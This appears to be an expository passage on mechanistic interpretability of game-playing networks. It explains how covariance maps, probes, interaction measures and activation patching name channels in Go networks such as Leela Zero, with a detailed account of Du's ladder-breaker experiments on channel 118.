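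Taufeeque and colleagues used an automatic method to look for the same kinds of channel in four other training runs. The method tries different shifts and both signs, and labels a channel if its AUC for some future movement exceeds 0.95. On the original network, its labels for box and player movement matched those from inspection with an F1 score of 73.7%. In the other four, it found 21 to 28 channels for box movement and 6 to 8 for player movement. These networks also had similar weights for extending plans and choosing between them, but the paper doesn't repeat the ablations or interventions on them. There is therefore evidence that the channels in these four networks predict future moves, but not yet that changing a labelled channel changes the move.

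## Naming channels in a Go network

Go is harder for covariance maps than chess, because the network's input contains almost none of the things players have names for. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19×19 board, and the stones stay in place unless the opponent captures them. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying all its liberties (*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, 2025). A group with only one liberty left is in atari.

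### Eighteen planes of stones

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) studies Leela Zero, an open copy of AlphaGo Zero. Its largest network has 40 residual blocks, 256 channels and 47 million parameters. The input has 18 planes. Eight hold the stones of the player to move, in the current position and the seven before it, and eight hold the opponent's stones for the same positions. The last two give the colour of the player to move.

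AlphaGo Zero had only one plane for colour, filled with ones when Black was to move and zeros when White was. Convolutions treat everything beyond the edge of the board as zero, so this plane showed where the board ended only on Black's turns, which gave Black a slight advantage. Leela Zero's extra plane removes the asymmetry.

A covariance map of the current position would use two planes with 722 entries in total, about as many as the 768 in chess. But each entry can only mean "my stone here" or "opponent's stone here". David Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) lists more input planes for KataGo, a stronger open program. Some mark stones with one, two or three liberties, and others mark stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, a sequence of repeated ataris. A map for KataGo could show "a stone in atari here", but only because Wu put that concept into the input. Du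 chose Leela Zero to avoid concepts built into the input.

The fourteen planes for earlier positions add less information than their number suggests. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) points out that the eight planes for one player are mostly the same, since each move adds only one stone. A unit's covariance with a stone in the current position would usually be almost equal to its covariance with the same stone one position earlier. The correction for companion pieces has to separate the effects of different inputs, which would be difficult with inputs this similar.

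The larger board helps in one way, because far more of a channel's units have their whole window on the board and so compute the same function.

| After | Reach in each direction | Points in Go with the whole window on the board | Squares in chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1 | 289 of 361 | 36 of 64 |
| First residual block | 3 | 169 | 4 |
| Second block | 5 | 81 | 0 |
| Third block | 7 | 25 | 0 |
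| Fourth block | 9 | 1 | 0 |

After the first block, a channel name that is correct at the centre of the Go board is also correct at 168 other points, provided it describes positions relative to the unit.

### Why averaging blurs Go patterns

A single Go concept is hard to match to a channel because it covers many arrangements of the stones around a point. A pattern's location on the board doesn't add to the difficulty, because the weights are shared and each unit responds to the stones around its own point.

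Suppose a unit has an activation of 8 when my stone on its point is on its own and in atari, and 0 otherwise. Three of the four neighbouring points then hold opponent's stones and the fourth is empty. Let this happen in 0.4% of positions, equally often for each choice of the empty point, and let each player have a stone on any given point in 20% of positions. The covariances are

my stone: 8 × 0.004 − 0.032 × 0.2 = 0.0256

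an opponent's stone on each neighbouring point: 8 × 0.003 − 0.032 × 0.2 = 0.0176.

The map would show my stone with an opponent's stone on all four sides, each at 69% opacity. This arrangement can never remain on the board, because the fourth stone would capture mine. A Go player might still guess "atari", but a unit that computes a suitably weighted sum of my stone and its opposing neighbours would have the same map.

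Larger groups make this worse because they can be in atari in more ways. Away from the edge, a single stone can be in atari in four ways. For a group of two that includes the unit's point, the second stone can lie in any of four directions and any of the pair's six liberties can be the last, which gives 24 ways. For a group of three there are 132. Across these arrangements, the same neighbouring point may hold my stone, the opponent's stone or nothing, so the covariances partly cancel.

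The network may not count liberties exactly either. In a comment on Du's study, Wu mentions positions where Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group is in atari. Wu expects Go networks to track something closer to "fighting liberties", the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. A group with two liberties can have three fighting liberties if the opponent must first make a preparatory move. A label based on the literal count might fit small groups but fail on large or complicated ones.

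Game phase would also make other stones appear faintly across the whole map, since the board fills up as the game goes on. Suppose half the sample is early positions and half is late ones, and each player has a stone on any given point in 5% of the early positions and 35% of the late ones, independently within each half. Over the whole sample, the covariance between stones on two different points is (0.05² + 0.35²)/2 − 0.2² = 0.0225, and the variance of each stone is 0.16. The map for a unit that responds to just one stone would then show stones of both colours at 14% opacity on every other point. Separate maps for early and late positions would remove these faint stones, but not the blurring of atari.

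### Other ways to look for Go concepts

Nobody appears to have published activation-input covariances for a Go network. The closest work is *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022), which collects 10,000 games with comments by human reviewers and trains probes on a network that learned from human games and on ELF OpenGo, an open program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Some probes predict whether a simple pattern is on the board, such as a wall (a row of four stones of one colour). Others predict whether the comment on a position mentions a term such as "atari".

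The probes for patterns reached an average AUC of 0.96 in the first network and 0.98 in ELF OpenGo, and they worked best in early layers. The probes for terms in comments averaged 0.68 and 0.70, and worked best in later layers. Tomlin and colleagues mostly blame the lower scores on the comments, because reviewers often don't mention an atari that both players can see.

A probe can score well on a word that the network probably doesn't represent. The probe for the control word "opponents" reached 0.85 and 0.89, well above the 0.69 and 0.73 for "atari". Tomlin and colleagues suggest that "opponents" correlates with certain Go concepts. These probes also combine a whole layer, so they don't name individual channels.

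Other researchers have measured combinations of stones directly, though for the network's evaluation and not for its channels. Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining AlphaGo*, estimated which neighbouring stones work together with a new stone in ELF OpenGo's evaluation. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, did something similar for KataGo with a formula that covers groups of any size. They selected ten stones in a position, removed them in all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and recorded KataGo's evaluation v each time. For a set S of stones, the "and" interaction is

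I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S,

where v(T) is the evaluation when only the stones in T remain of the ten. For two stones this is the same test that would separate "and" from "or" for AlphaZero's opposing pawns. They define "or" interactions in a similar way.

More than 90% of the interactions had only small effects, but explaining one position still took about 100 to 250 interactions. The researchers therefore looked for groups of stones that several interactions share, and divided the credit using a method from *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023). Professional players found many of the results familiar and a few puzzling. In one position, a group of four stones counted 1.34 in White's favour, but swapping one of the four for another stone already on the board changed this to 1.71 in Black's favour.

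Removing stones can also create boards unlike any in training. In real games both players have about the same number of stones, and Zhou and colleagues found that KataGo's evaluation levels off when one side has many more, which produced complicated interactions that they had to correct for. The formula would also work for channels if a unit's activation replaced v, and it could distinguish atari from a plain sum of neighbouring stones.

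### Channels that Du named from the weights

Du named channels from the network's weights and from pictures of activations on particular boards, without using covariances or probes. Du counts layers from 0, starting after the first residual block, so Du's layer 0 corresponds to AlphaZero's layer 2. The simplest channels record where each player's stones are, all the way through the network. These would be the easiest to name from a covariance map, since the most solid piece in each unit's map should be a stone on that unit's own point.

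To find channels that affect the choice of move, Du worked backwards from the output. A move in Go, as *Learning to Play* notes, is the coordinate of a stone, so the policy needs only 361 scores and one more for passing. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes how AlphaGo Zero computes these scores, and Leela Zero computes them the same way. At every point, the network combines the 256 channels into two numbers, which gives two grids of 361 numbers each. A final layer turns these 722 numbers into 362 scores. Du found that for ordinary moves this layer mostly adds the two grids together. The weights that combine the channels into the grids therefore show which channels matter most. Channel 166 has the largest positive weight for one grid, and channel 24 has the largest for the other.

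Channel 166 looks like the policy, with high activations on the best moves. Du checked this on 50 boards by multiplying the channel's activations by the factor that best matched them to the final policy, then measuring the remaining difference at each layer. Du did the same with the average of all channels to show that scaling alone did not explain the match.

In Du's example, "how good it is to play here" is a better name for channel 166 than a covariance map would probably have suggested. The name refers to the network's output, not to any arrangement of stones. The channel is active only on empty points, even in layer 0. Suppose each player has a stone on a unit's point in 20% of positions, and the unit's activation is 0 when the point is occupied and averages 5 when it is empty. The overall average is 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the covariance with either player's stone on that point is −0.2 × 3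 = −0.6. AlphaZero's maps omit negative values, so the unit's own point would be blank. The map would show only nearby stones that tend to make a move there attractive, and a reader would name the unit after those.

Channel 24 holds similar information shifted down one row, so its activation at a point describes the move on the point directly above. McGrath and colleagues had warned that AlphaZero's architecture favours keeping information on its own square but does not enforce this, and in this Go network the information does move. A name that assumes each unit describes the move at its own point would be wrong everywhere in this channel.

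Passing has no point of its own on the board, so the network uses the top row of the shifted grid, which the shift leaves free. Du found that the score for passing depends mostly on this row. The other grid contributes weakly and unevenly, with its third row from the bottom counting most. This suggested that strong moves in that row should make the network more likely to pass, which pictures of activations would not have suggested. Du built a board with such moves and compared it with the same board turned in the other directions. Turning a Go board doesn't change the game, but the network gave passing two to three times as much probability on the first board as on the turned ones.

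This is unusually good evidence for an interpretation, because Du derived the prediction from the weights and then tested it on new inputs. The result also means units in the top row can need different names from the rest of their channel. A covariance map of a unit that affects the score for passing might show stones all over the board, because players pass at the end of the game.

To evaluate a position, Leela Zero combines all 256 channels into one 19×19 grid, computes 256 numbers from it, and combines those into a single value. Only 55 of the 256 numbers matter, six that raise the value and 49 that lower it. Du found that the two sets draw on the grid in checkerboard patterns, offset from each other by one column. The same grid value can therefore raise the evaluation at one point and lower it at the next, so a name like "the player to move is winning" could fit a channel on half of its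 points and be backwards on the other half. Checkerboards in convolutional networks usually come from operations that skip points or pool neighbouring ones, but Leela Zero has neither, and the patterns remain unexplained.

### Names from pictures alone

Wu named channels in an earlier Go network by looking at their activations. In notes from 2017 and 2018, published under the name lightvector, Wu describes a network that learned to predict human moves. It took the average and maximum of each of 16 channels over the whole board, so that distant parts of the board could affect a move. Of the 11 channels that Wu gave readable names, four distinguish phases of the game, four show where play is urgent, two show who controls which regions, and one marks ko fights, in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone. The other five are active near the last two moves, in ways that Wu could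 not explain.

The ko channel's name has some support beyond the pictures. A player in a ko fight has to make a threat elsewhere before recapturing, and the network suggested such threats far across the board only when there was a ko. Removing the whole mechanism also made the network's predictions worse, but that removes all 16 channels together, so it doesn't test any one name. Wu could have patched the ko channel alone, using its activations from a similar board without a ko, and checked whether the network stopped suggesting distant threats.

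### Ladder breakers and channel 118

Du ran a patching experiment of this kind on ladders. A ladder can start when a white stone has two liberties and Black occupies one of them. White extends to the other and has two liberties again, Black takes one of those, and so on, and the stones form a diagonal staircase across the board. At the edge White has nowhere left to extend, and Black captures the whole group. But if another white stone, called a ladder breaker, already lies on the path, White can connect to it and escape.

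Human beginners learn this quickly, but programs often get it wrong, including ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero has no planes for ladders, yet it can judge simple ones. Du generated 50 pairs of boards with the start of a ladder, Black to move, and a breaker on one board of each pair. Without a breaker, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7%. With one, it gave 3.4%. (These figures come from averaging the logarithms of the probabilities.)

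Du then processed the boards without a breaker, but replaced some activations with those from the matching boards with a breaker. The effect of a replacement is

effect = (log p after patching − log p without breaker) / (log p with breaker − log p without breaker).

An effect of 0% means the replacement changed nothing, and 100% means the network treated the board as if the breaker were there. Replacing channel 118 in layers 0 to 4 had an effect of 79.9%. Replacing the next most important channel, 244, had an effect of 15.7%.

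| Board | Average log probability of the ladder move | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No breaker | −0.925 | 39.7% |
| No breaker, channel 244 patched | −1.31 | 27.0% |
| No breaker, channel 118 patched | −2.88 | 5.6% |
| Breaker | −3.375 | 3.4% |

Patching channel 118 replaces only 5 × 361 = 1,805 numbers. This is evidence that changing the activation changes play, which is the strongest of the four claims one can make with a label. It also shows that a single channel can be worth studying for this purpose, despite the general argument for studying directions instead.

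The rest of the calculation is much harder to trace. Du looked for the earlier activations that produce channel 118's signal and identified 154 combinations of layer and channel, but together they had an effect of only 31.5%. When Du patched each channel in every layer, 152 of the 256 had an effect of at least 1%. The effects of separate patches need not add up to 100%, because some can be negative, as they were for several late layers.

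The experiment also covers only ladders running from the upper right to the lower left. The network has separate mechanisms for the four directions. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, who worked on this part of the project, found a similar early channel for each of the other three directions.

### Why "ladder detector" is the wrong name

Channel 118 doesn't depend on there being a ladder, though it would be natural to call it a ladder detector based on the patching results. Du moved one of the black stones so that there was no longer a ladder. The policy changed completely, but channel 118's activations stayed nearly the same. Later layers must therefore combine its signal with other information about whether a ladder exists.

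The patching experiment could not have revealed this, because all 100 boards contained a ladder, so it could not test whether the signal depends on one. Even Du's term, "breaker indicator", only describes what the signal does when there is a ladder. A name like "an opponent's stone lies on the diagonal to the lower left" might describe the channel better in general. One could test that name by moving the stone off the diagonal, changing its colour and varying its distance, on boards with and without a ladder.

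A covariance map could help here, because ordinary games contain few ladders. For example, ten points on a diagonal might each hold an opponent's stone in 20% of positions, independently. One unit has an activation of 8 whenever at least one of these stones is there. Another has an activation of 8 only when there is a ladder and exactly one of the ten points holds a stone. This happens in one position in a thousand, and the stone is equally likely to be on any of the ten points.

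| Unit | Covariance with a stone on each of the ten points |
|---|---|
| Active for any stone on the diagonal | 8 × 0.2 − 7.14 × 0.2 = 0.172 |
| Active only for a ladder with a breaker | 8 × 0.0001 − 0.008 × 0.2 = −0.0008 |

The first unit's map would show a diagonal line of stones. The true breaker detector's map would leave out the breaker, because each point holds a stone less often when this unit is active (10%) than in general (20%). So a clear diagonal in channel 118's map would be evidence against a name that requires a ladder. The map would not show that later layers use the channel to judge ladders. Finding that out required patching.

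### Channels that seemed to play out the ladder

Du also wanted to know whether the network searches ahead internally, following a ladder move by move before judging it. A few channels seemed to do this, because their activations traced the ladder's future path. But when Du tested them, they had no causal role in the network's judgement of the ladder move.

The pictures may still accurately describe what these channels contain. Those contents could be a by-product of other calculations, or they could affect something the experiment did not measure, such as the evaluation. But the experiment rules out using the pictures as evidence that the network judges ladders by playing them out.

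In Du's example board, information needs at least four layers to travel from the breaker to the ladder move, and channel 118 clearly distinguishes the two boards by layer 4. Du concludes from this timing that the network evaluates ladders with simple heuristics. Wu's experiments make this plausible because when lightvector networks learned to identify ladders directly, three or four residual blocks were enough for ladders about ten points long. Near that limit, however, the networks sometimes gave a working ladder a probability of only 70%, compared with more than 95% for shorter ones.
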